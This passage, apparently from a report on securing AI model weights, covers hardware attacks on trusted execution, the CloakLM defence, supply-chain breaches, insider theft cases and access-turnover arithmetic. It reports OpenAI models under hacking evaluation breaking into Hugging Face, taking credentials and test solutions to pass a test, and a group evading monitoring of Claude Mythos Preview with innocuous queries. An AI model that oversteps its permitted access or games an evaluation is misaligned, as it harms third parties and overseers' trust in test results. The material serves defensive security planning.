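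The manufacturers say their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) accepts that TEE.fail compromised encrypted data but announces no fix, because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope. Keysight agrees that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded them. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud company's guarded data centre, where few people touch the servers and the operator has a reputation to lose. It is much less reasonable for an on-premises deployment, because the customer has the machine for years and can open it in private.

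Confidential computing still makes theft harder there for an intruder who breaks in over the network, or for an administrator who is willing to copy a file but not to tamper with a server. The low cost of the attacks is more worrying, because RAND's SL4 is supposed to withstand operations costing up to $10 million, while these devices are within the $1,000 budget of the least capable attackers RAND considers. An amateur would still need access to the machine, so the customer has to rely on locks, guards and staff vetting to prevent it. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could also install the WireTap device through the supply chain, so the customer would have to inspect deliveries and replacement parts too.

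Other attacks may follow. Intel also thanks two researchers at the security company Fortanix for describing a potential attack that uses a device to replay earlier memory contents.

### CloakLM: hiding how the weights are laid out

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, is designed to make stolen data harder to use. When ordinary software loads a model at startup, the server sends the weights to the GPU over an internal connection called PCIe, usually without encryption. The software sends the layers in order and stores them in large unbroken blocks, where they stay for as long as the model is in service. Someone who captures the raw data can therefore work out where each layer begins and reconstruct the model. Earlier researchers had shown that this was possible by monitoring the connection or by reading the GPU's memory from another machine.

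CloakLM disrupts this in three ways. It fills the connection with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data through it. It shuffles the order in which the layers load. It also scatters the weights across the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pages and can move them again while the model is running. The legitimate software keeps a map of where the weights are, so the model's answers don't change.

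The researchers tested the defence on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a copy of the GPU's memory in about eight hours, but they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time when the defence was on. This is because a 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, far too many to try one by one.

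They also tested an attacker who listens to the connection. They had no listening hardware, so they recorded the transfers in software and simulated the rest. The target was a small image classifier that chose between two answers. Without CloakLM, the attack recovered it perfectly. When CloakLM shuffled the layers, the accuracy of the recovered model fell from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than chance.

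The defence has little effect on performance. It caused no measurable delay in the models' replies, and the extra traffic added between 9.1 seconds (for the 8-billion-parameter model) and 35.5 seconds (for the 30-billion one) to their loading time. Scattering the pages took about another 1.5 seconds per GPU. This compares well with the permanent slowdown from confidential computing, but CloakLM offers a weaker kind of protection and is meant to work alongside it.

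The tests fall well short of the designers' own standard. Jain and colleagues say that CloakLM succeeds if rebuilding a stolen model takes more effort than training an equivalent one from scratch, but they gave their attacker only eight hours. A real thief could work on the captured data for months. The pages still contain the true weights, so a thief who could tell which pages belong together would not have to try every order. The extra traffic is a modest obstacle, as it increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to a little over eight minutes. The researchers accept that determined attackers may eventually get round the defence.

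CloakLM's main limitation for on-premises deployment is that it relies on the server's operating system, drivers and other software being trustworthy. Anyone who controls that software can read the map and undo the shuffling. This design suits a developer that runs its own software on machines rented from a cloud company. But a customer that owns the server normally controls the operating system too, so CloakLM cannot defend against the customer's administrators.

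## Contractors and suppliers: Claude Mythos Preview and Hugging Face

A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers still gives many other companies some form of access. Contractors test its models before release, data companies prepare training material, and software suppliers write the tools its engineers install. Each of these companies has its own staff, passwords and suppliers, which the developer can rarely inspect. Supply chain attacks are one of RAND's nine categories, and two incidents in 2026 illustrate what they involve. In April, a small private group turned out to be using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. In July, an intruder spent four and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

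### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected companies so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software first. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that there were about 40 of these companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it had used the preview to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities.

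On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Slashdot, a technology news site, quoted the report at length under the same title. The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members look for unreleased models. Some run bots that search public websites such as GitHub for details that developers have left exposed.

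One member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic's. This person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company that had hired them to test the models. The group then guessed the new model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for its other models. A recent data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to several developers, had revealed that format.

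Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems that an outside company uses for its work with Anthropic. It had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

These reports describe use of the model, and none describes a theft of weights, although Fortune's headline was that the group had "leaked" Mythos, a word people also used when miqu appeared online. Unlike the people who downloaded miqu, the Discord group had only query access, which Anthropic could end by closing the account.

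Most of the story comes from one anonymous person, though Bloomberg also saw documents. That person, who appears from the quoted passages to have been the contractor, said the group meant no harm but had an obvious interest in saying so. According to this source, the group never gave Mythos a cybersecurity task and kept to requests such as building simple websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. If so, a monitor that looked only for hacking requests would have missed the group. A check on which accounts were using Mythos would have been more likely to catch it, because the contractor's account should not have been among them.

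The source also said the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. That would suggest a general weakness in how Anthropic assigned permissions to evaluators, rather than a single mistake on launch day.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. The same reasoning applied to LLaMA's 4,000 recipients. But the reported route ran through a contractor that was already evaluating Anthropic's models, not through the companies on Anthropic's list, so a security team that had vetted all 40 companies perfectly would still have missed it. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model if a Discord group could, but he offered no separate evidence of that.

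### From a security scanner to Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026), so a breach there can expose information about several competing developers. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used open-source package that connects applications to AI services. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks computer attacks, called Mercor the first organisation to confirm a breach through LiteLLM.

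The attack on LiteLLM had itself started with a supplier. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, in the automated pipeline that tests and publishes new versions of their package. Attackers had compromised Trivy. In Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer identified three weaknesses that turned this into a breach of their own product:

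- The pipeline did not fix (or "pin") the version of Trivy, so it could fetch a new and malicious one without anybody deciding to install it.
- Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, so the scanner could read information meant for other steps.
- That environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

A scanner needs to read code but doesn't need to publish anything. Because of the shared environment, whoever controlled the scanner could do both.

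On 24 March 2026 the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository Python programmers install packages from. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the added code searched a computer for passwords, cloud keys and similar secrets and sent them to a server whose address imitated LiteLLM's. The code ran whenever Python started on that computer, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, according to an alert from NHS Digital (2026), which handles technology for England's health service.

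Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but NHS Digital reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM also advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check for the malicious versions. A company deciding whether to replace its passwords should use the longest of these periods, because replacing passwords unnecessarily does much less harm than missing a theft.

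The link from LiteLLM to Mercor is well supported, since Mercor confirmed it. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* traces the same chain back to Trivy. The contents of the stolen data are much less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, but Mercor did not immediately answer The Record's questions about the claim. Fortune said that reports of the breach exposing customers' secret AI projects were unconfirmed. Only Bloomberg's source connects the stolen data to the format of Anthropic's model locations. The connection is plausible, because a company that works with a developer's models may well keep records of where to find them.

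### How the pieces combined

The group needed to know that Mythos existed, where it was, and how to get the server to accept a request. They learned the name from Anthropic's announcement, and the Mercor data reportedly showed how Anthropic named the locations of its models. The contractor's account had the permission they needed for the server to accept their request.

Each piece looks minor on its own. Mercor's staff could reasonably have treated a naming format as trivial next to customers' source code or personal data. Anthropic could have regarded an evaluator's account as low-risk because the evaluator had a legitimate job and only query access. Neither company was well placed to see both pieces, and the group combined them less than a month after the LiteLLM attack.

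The account mattered far more than the model's address. Someone who guesses a private model's address should be refused access unless their account is on the list for that model. The guess apparently worked because Anthropic's systems, or its vendor's, accepted an account meant for other models. It is not public whether those systems lacked a separate list for Mythos or whether someone had added the contractor to it by mistake.

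The group might also have succeeded without the Mercor breach. The contractor already worked with Anthropic's models and could probably see what their locations looked like, and other members had bots searching GitHub. Better data security at Mercor might have made the guess take longer, but even a correct guess would not have given the group access if Anthropic had limited the account to the models under evaluation.

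A threat model should therefore assess a leaked detail by what people with existing accounts could do with it. When a supplier announces a breach, the developer should find out what the supplier knew about its systems, assume that attackers now know it too, and check whether that knowledge lets anyone with an existing account do more than before. Anthropic had at least a few days to do this, since Mercor had confirmed its breach by the end of March.

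### What the intruder reached at Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores model weights for other people, so an intruder there could in principle do more than send queries. The company disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, which it was testing for hacking ability, were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

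The intrusion began in the system that processes datasets uploaded by users. A malicious dataset gave the intruder control of one processing server, where it collected credentials and used them to move into several internal clusters (groups of servers managed together). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave a first account of the damage. The company published a fuller account on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

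| Part of Hugging Face | What the company found |
|---|---|
| Servers | The intruder controlled a processing server and entered several internal clusters |
| Credentials | It took cloud and cluster credentials, and several that Hugging Face's services used |
| Source-code systems | It reached them |
| Published software | Hugging Face checked its packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and found them clean |
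| Customers' datasets | It accessed five, which appear to relate to tests of hacking ability |
| Customers' records | It read only technical data about searches |
| Public models and hosted applications | Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering |

OpenAI's account is consistent with this. The company said its models took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database and that all the evidence pointed to a narrow attempt to pass the test. Neither company reported that the intruder had copied a customer's private model.

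Hugging Face's findings changed between its two disclosures. On 16 July it reported access to "internal datasets" and was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. By 27 July it knew that the intruder had reached five customer datasets. The company was right to publish early, but any customer that closed its own review on the basis of the first notice would have missed the change. Customers should open an entry in their threat model when a supplier first reports an incident, and keep it open until the supplier has finished investigating.

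The reassuring findings mostly describe what the intruder did, which can be much less than it was able to do. No unauthorised package shipped, but that "doesn't mean 'no write access existed'", as Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. There is some reason to think it did exist. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the intruder obtained a shared credential belonging to a cluster's most powerful group of administrators. Such a credential normally lets its holder change whatever runs on the cluster. The published findings do not establish whether the credential would also have let the intruder alter the model files that customers download.

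Reading those files would have mattered little for public models, since anyone can download them. A change to a popular model's files could have reached everyone who downloaded it that week. A customer can check for such a change by computing a fingerprint of the file and comparing it with one the publisher recorded before 9 July. This check is reliable only if the publisher kept that record off the platform, because an intruder who can replace a model there might also replace the fingerprint beside it.

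The investigation could also have given another supplier access to secrets. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models through APIs, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. Hugging Face pointed out that this also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Other companies would benefit from choosing a model for this work before an incident, when they have time to check it.

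### Suppliers who can use, read or change a model

The Mythos Preview and Hugging Face cases involve quite different kinds of supplier access, and how well a developer can repair the damage depends on which kind the supplier had.

| What the supplier can do | Typical supplier | Likely harm | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | A contractor that evaluates it through an API | Unauthorised queries | It can stop further queries by closing the account |
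| Read the weights | A company that runs the servers and can open the file | An uncontrolled copy | No |
| Change the weights | A company that maintains the servers or their built-in software | Corrupted answers for everyone who uses the system | Yes, if it notices the change and has a clean copy |

A developer can't reliably tell from a contract which row a supplier belongs in. LiteLLM passes requests to models, which requires no access to weights, but its malicious versions collected cloud keys from any computer they were installed on. If one of those keys gave access to a developer's stored weights, the attackers could have read the weights even though LiteLLM itself only handled queries. A developer should therefore classify a supplier by everything its software can reach on the machines where it runs.

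Write access is the easiest kind to overlook, because a supplier can have it without any permission to use or see the model. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report by the security company Eclypsium on attacks that use such access. To run a model, a server copies the weights from storage into working memory. This involves the operating system, the drivers for the graphics chips, and firmware (software built into the hardware), among other components. An attacker who controls one of these components may be able to change the weights while the model is running.

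Eclypsium considers the host machine's ordinary software the easiest target. It warns that a subtle change could make a model more likely to recommend an unsafe software component, or to weaken the checks one computer uses to confirm another's identity. If programmers used that model to write code, the attacker could break into the software they produced. Lyngaas (2026) reported on the same research for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers*, and stressed the danger to people who ask a chatbot for advice.

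Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration. Writing for Eclypsium in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) says such a compromise could go undetected by traditional security controls. This is plausible because an attacker who changes only the weights in memory leaves the stored file intact, so it still matches its fingerprint. Restarting the model would reload the correct weights, but malicious firmware could repeat the change each time.

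Limits on outgoing data don't help much here either, because a saboteur might alter a small share of the weights and send nothing out.

Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about these attacks. Nvidia's participation makes the result more credible, because a chip maker gains little from exaggerating weaknesses in AI servers. The research is a demonstration, so it gives less reason to think that such attacks are common. An attacker would first need to compromise a server or one of its components, and most criminals who managed that would find easier ways to profit from it. The risk is more serious for a model that banks, hospitals or government agencies rely on, because a patient attacker could gain a lot from a small, lasting change.

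Relevant suppliers include the server's manufacturer, the companies that write its firmware updates, and the technicians who repair it. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, adds counterfeit chips to the list. A developer can ask the model a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones, which should reveal broad damage but probably not a Trojan triggered by a rare phrase. Attestation makes it harder to replace the server's software unnoticed, but a check at startup cannot by itself detect what an attacker does later.

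### Would the usual remedies have worked?

Security advisers commonly recommend that a company give each supplier its own credentials, so that it can trace a problem to its source and cut off one supplier without affecting the others. Separate credentials would have helped at Hugging Face, where noze reports that clusters shared an administrator credential. If each cluster had required its own, a single stolen credential would have given access to only one cluster. Separate credentials would have done little to keep the Discord group away from Mythos, because the contractor apparently had a valid account. That account needed to be restricted to a list of specific models, with access to any new model denied by default.

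A company can also make its credentials expire quickly. Dholakia and Jaff are replacing LiteLLM's permanent publishing passwords with temporary ones, so that a thief has little time to use a stolen one. But malicious code already running in the pipeline can use a temporary credential while it remains valid, so the company also has to keep untrusted programs away from where it issues and uses credentials.

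LiteLLM has begun doing so by separating its pipeline into four environments, for tests of individual components, tests of the whole system, security scans and publication. If it had done this before March, the malicious scanner would have had no access to publishing credentials. This is the most convincing remedy for LiteLLM's breach, because it would have worked even if nobody had noticed that Trivy was compromised.

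Separating a supplier's environment from the developer's own systems is less effective when what it protects has to be available inside the supplier's environment. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the group moved from the vendor's environment into Anthropic's systems, so that boundary may have held. The group could still use Mythos because the model was reachable from the vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* criticised restricting access through vendor environments instead of technical controls. A developer that uses such environments should decide for each new model which of them can reach it.

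A software inventory lists every component a company uses, with its version. On 24 March, a company with a complete inventory could have searched for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and known within minutes which machines to isolate. This was harder for companies without one, because other packages can install LiteLLM automatically and many users may not have known they had it. However, an inventory would not have stopped the installation, and the malicious code could send out a computer's secrets long before anyone searched.

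Pinned software versions protected some LiteLLM customers. LiteLLM reports that the attack did not affect those who ran its official Docker image, a packaged copy of the software with fixed versions of its components. Waiting before installing new versions has a similar effect. PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted the malicious packages by 16:00 on the day they appeared, so a company that waited even one day would have avoided them. However, the same rule delays urgent security repairs, so a company needs some way to make exceptions. A slower attack might also outlast the waiting period.

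LiteLLM now signs its Docker images so that customers can check that an image came from LiteLLM. The company also compared its 20 previous PyPI releases with the published source code and found that they matched. This comparison can detect the kind of tampering used in the attack, in which the attackers uploaded packages directly to PyPI without putting the malicious code in LiteLLM's main source repository. Signing alone doesn't protect customers if an attacker steals the signing key along with the publishing credentials, which could have happened in the old shared environment.

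Limits on onward access address how permission passed from Anthropic to an evaluation company, then to an individual contractor, and then to a group of friends online. A contract can forbid subcontracting without approval and require the supplier to name each person who will use a model. It can also require the supplier to revoke each person's access when their work ends, since former staff often keep it too long. But the members of a Discord channel have signed nothing, and another clause will not stop a contractor who is willing to break the rules.

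Technical limits are harder to evade. A developer can tie each account to a named person and an approved computer, so that a shared password won't work on other computers. It can also set a low limit on queries and ask the supplier to explain unusual use. A contractor could still sit at the approved computer and type in a friend's requests, but these measures make it difficult for a whole group to use the model every day for weeks.

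The developer can limit what suppliers know as well as what they can do. Mercor could not have lost details of Anthropic's systems that it had never received or had already deleted. Suppliers need some of these details to do their work, so a developer should still assume that the locations of its models will become public and make sure that knowing them is not enough to gain access to the models.

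## Employees who leave: the xAI, Apple and OpenAI cases

A developer's own engineers usually have more access to its models than any contractor does, and all of them eventually leave. Some copy files before they resign, and an account may keep working after its owner has gone. Even engineers who follow the rules take what they know to their next job.

In two recent lawsuits, xAI and Apple describe such departures in detail. xAI's case concerns confidential information about a chatbot, and Apple's concerns hardware designs. Neither is known to involve frontier model weights, but both are useful to a developer planning its defences because a departing employee could take weights through the same accounts, laptops and personal storage.

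### xAI and Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former researcher Xuechen Li in a Californian federal court on 28 August 2025. Li had joined in February 2024 among its first 20 or so engineers and had helped to develop and train its chatbot, Grok. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarised the complaint, which gives only xAI's side.

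| Date in 2025 | What xAI alleges |
|---|---|
| 23 and 25 July | Li received the proceeds of selling about $7 million of company shares |
| 25 July | He copied trade secrets onto his own devices |
| 28 July | He resigned, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August |
| 11 August | xAI found the copying in a routine review of security logs; Li changed the password of an account that held copied files |
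| 14 and 15 August | He confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note, with a criminal lawyer present |
| 18 August | He handed over devices and authorised a search, but the new password kept xAI out of the account |

Li did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions. The confession, too, is xAI's account of what he said and wrote.

The complaint against Li did not name OpenAI as a defendant or allege that he ever worked there. xAI sued OpenAI separately, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge did not allow another attempt. She found no plausible allegation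 that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used the information. Her ruling did not settle whether Li copied the files.

If xAI's dates are right, closing Li's account when he resigned would not have prevented the copying, because he had finished copying three days earlier. The log review caught it eight days before he was due to start at OpenAI, but 17 days after it happened. That would be plenty of time to move a stolen weight file to other computers. A faster review would have shortened this period, but a limit on what staff can copy could have stopped the transfer itself.

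Many employees sell shares without leaving, and xAI says it allowed this sale because it wanted to keep the employee. The sale may look like a warning in hindsight, but a company that treated every sale as a sign of theft would investigate many innocent people.

### Apple and the laptop that still worked

Apple sued OpenAI and its hardware business, io, on 10 July 2026, along with two former Apple employees who had joined OpenAI, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. Forlini (2026) went through the 41-page complaint for Fortune in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*.

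Liu, an electrical engineer, had spent eight years at Apple before he joined OpenAI in January 2026. Apple alleges that he kept at least one work laptop and ignored requests for an exit interview. He then allegedly found a previously unknown bug in Apple's authentication system that let him reach the company's network storage from that laptop. Apple says he downloaded dozens of confidential files, including details of unreleased products. He had also allegedly entered the network through the work computer of Yu-Ting Peng, who was still an Apple employee and later joined OpenAI.

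The bug left Liu with access for weeks after his employment ended, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026). Apple found it while investigating messages between Liu and Peng. If the two had not discussed the access on devices Apple could examine, the company might have kept believing it had ended Liu's access.

The allegations against Tan, who became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, concern recruitment. Apple says that before leaving, he obtained a document describing its security procedures for departing employees, and it believes that people he recruited used the document to evade those procedures. He also allegedly advised recruits not to tell Apple they were going to OpenAI, so that they could stay at Apple as long as possible.

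OpenAI told Fortune in July that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". It has since said it knows of no evidence that Apple's complaint has merit, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that in October OpenAI in turn accused a former employee of giving Apple files about an unreleased AI product, and asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims.

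On 13 October the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over certain documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about the preservation of evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reported that he also said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, and that OpenAI then offered not to use the disputed information while the case continues. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, adds that OpenAI agreed to collect forensic images (complete copies for investigators) of 14 employees' devices. These interim steps don't decide whether anyone took Apple's secrets. A company can promise not to use information without conceding that it has any, although AppleInsider's headline presents the offer as close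 to an admission.

Apple has far more experience of guarding secrets than most AI developers. If its account is accurate, it still failed to recover a laptop, block its user's access or notice him using a colleague's computer. A developer should test whether a leaver's access has ended, for instance by trying the old credentials. It can also compare its list of former staff with its server logs every day. That comparison could have revealed Liu's laptop despite the bug, if the logs recorded whose laptop it was. It would not have revealed his use of Peng's computer, because that activity would probably have appeared under her name.

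### The recording device at OpenAI

The third case involved a current employee. On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room that executives used. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

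Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports the allegations in the Justice Department's press release. OpenAI determined that someone had installed the device about two days before staff found it, and that its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say cameras recorded Alfozan, the charged employee, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. On 5 October he allegedly went in and seemed to look behind the television. That same day, OpenAI's security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and allegedly found his wallet and a similar device. He had also allegedly used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars.

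OpenAI fired Alfozan, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in November, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage.

The evidence that he was spying for Saudi Arabia is much weaker than the evidence about the device. Judge Alex Tse first held him without bail as a flight risk, then on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the defence had told the judge that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work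 for a foreign government. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, citing his ties to Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* said a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported for Nextgov that researchers had concluded AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That advice is sensible but only partly fits this case. By the prosecutors' account, OpenAI had already decided that Alfozan should not be in the room, so a stricter rule would have changed little. The company lacked a reliable way to enforce the rule, such as a lock that opened only for authorized badges. Limits on who could look up executives' rooms and calendars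 might also have helped.

The problem may also predate this case. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The five spoke anonymously, and warnings that old are weak evidence about the company's security now.

### Access, copies and knowledge

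The revocation lag is the time between the end of a leaver's right to access and the developer's actual removal of that access. The developer has to find every account, stored key, open session, shared password and laptop the person could use. If it misses one, the lag continues until somebody notices. Shared passwords are especially awkward because the developer has to change them for everyone who stays. The developer also has to remove access for people who move to another team, since they often keep permission to read the weights after they no longer need it.

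Closing an account has no effect on files an employee has already copied. Restrictions that begin when somebody gives notice may also come too late. Li allegedly copied files before he resigned, and Tan allegedly advised the Apple employees he was recruiting for OpenAI to hide their plans. Limits on copying therefore need to cover all staff all the time. Once a copy is out, the developer depends on the former employee's cooperation or on a court. xAI obtained permission to search Li's devices but says it still could not open the account that mattered. A court order can restrain a company like OpenAI, which is easy to find and has a reputation to protect, but it would do little about weights that a former employee had posted anonymously.

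A former employee can't memorise terabytes of weights, but they can remember how the developer trained the model, which experiments failed and how the security team watches for theft, and no one can revoke that knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the first two kinds of knowledge "algorithmic insights", a term for the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They list 44 ways these insights can leak, including ordinary conversation and a glimpse of someone's screen. The experts they consulted thought leaks through people and poor internal processes were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. A recorder in an executive meeting room would collect this sort of information without giving anyone access to the weights.

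The same study found that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2^(12/8), or 2.8, times as much computing power as the leader, which gives a rough idea of what the knowledge is worth. One recruit is unlikely to close that whole gap, because no single person knows every improvement and many are public. The rival would also still have to pay for a training run, which a thief with the weights would not. The knowledge also goes out of date as the former employer improves its methods, but the new employer can use it without leaving any trace in the old one's logs.

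The central principle in protecting insights, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. A company has to do this while people are still employed. An engineer who has worked on only one part of the training process can take only knowledge of that part when they leave. The drawback is that researchers often make progress by learning what other teams have tried. At the two highest of the study's five levels of protection, a company might also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication and vet them to government standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights, because a company can lock up a file without having to control every conversation at work.

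A company may reasonably protect its weights and its insights at different levels. In the study's example, a developer protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at only the second. However, insights can never be safer than the weights, since someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

Knowledge of the security system is easier to deal with. If Tan's recruits did use knowledge of Apple's procedures for leavers to get round them, Apple can change the procedures. When an important member of its security team leaves, a developer can similarly move its weights, replace its keys and change what triggers an alert. It should also prefer defences that still work when an attacker knows about them, because many former employees will eventually have that knowledge.

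### How turnover adds up

Suppose 40 of a developer's employees can read the weights, and each year ten of them leave and ten new people replace them. After three years, 70 people (40 + 10 × 3) have had access. A list of current permissions would show only 40 names, but any of the 30 who left might have kept a copy.

Suppose also that the developer takes an average of 14 days to remove a leaver's access. The average number of former employees who still have access at any moment is the number who leave each year multiplied by the lag in years, or 10 × 14/365, which is about 0.38. If departures are spread randomly through the year and every lag is 14 days, the chance that at least one former employee still has access on any given day is about 32 per cent.

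An average lag can hide the worst cases. If nine of the ten leavers lose their access immediately and the tenth keeps it for 140 days, the average is still 14 days and the result is still 0.38. But the tenth person has almost five months to discover that the account works and decide what to do with it. Apple's alleged bug would have produced such an outlier, so a developer should check its longest lag as well as its average.

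The next table compares two remedies, a shorter lag and fewer posts, assuming that a quarter of the staff leave each year in every case.

| Posts that can read the weights | Revocation lag | People who have had access after three years | Former employees with live access, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 days | 70 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 1 day | 70 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 14 days | 35 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 1 day | 35 | 0.01 |

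Shortening the lag before former employees lose access nearly removes the danger from live accounts, but it leaves 70 people who could have made a copy. Halving the number of posts with access halves both figures. A developer can usually shorten the lag without much disruption, since former employees don't need access to its servers. Reducing the number of posts is harder, because the people who hold them presumably need access for their work.

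### How few people can have access?

This difficulty affected RAND's 2024 study of model weights. Its 32 experts included 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, but only two specialists in insider threats. The experts disagreed about cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens.

If a developer gives fewer people access to the weights, it can vet and monitor each one more closely, and it has fewer departures to handle. But engineers need access to train the model, make it run faster and repair it when it fails at night, and a group of 20 may not include everyone with the right skills. Staff who have to wait for one of the 20 may start sharing accounts or making unofficial copies, which would leave the developer worse off than if it had officially given 40 people access. A small group also gives anyone planning bribery or extortion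 a shorter list of targets.

The proposed compromise is to let many people work with the model through the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND requires from SL3 upwards. An engineer could start a training run or measure the model's internal activity and receive the results, while the weights stayed on the server.

In the example above, suppose 36 of the 40 people can do their jobs this way and four administrators still need to read the file. If one administrator leaves each year, then after three years seven people will have been able to copy the weights, compared with 70 before. A former engineer whose account stayed open by mistake could misuse the model until someone closed the account, but could not download it.

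This works only if the developer counts all the administrators. Anyone who can change the interface, grant permissions or restore a backup can probably obtain the weights, whatever their job title. The interface may have flaws, and its outputs need limits so that nobody can copy the weights out in small pieces. Even with the interface, the 36 engineers would learn as much about the model's design as they did before.

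## Models stored on phones and other devices

A developer can limit how many employees can read a model's weights, but it loses that control when it sells a product containing the model, because every buyer gets a copy. Companies accept this because a local model answers quickly, works without an internet connection and keeps the user's data on the device.

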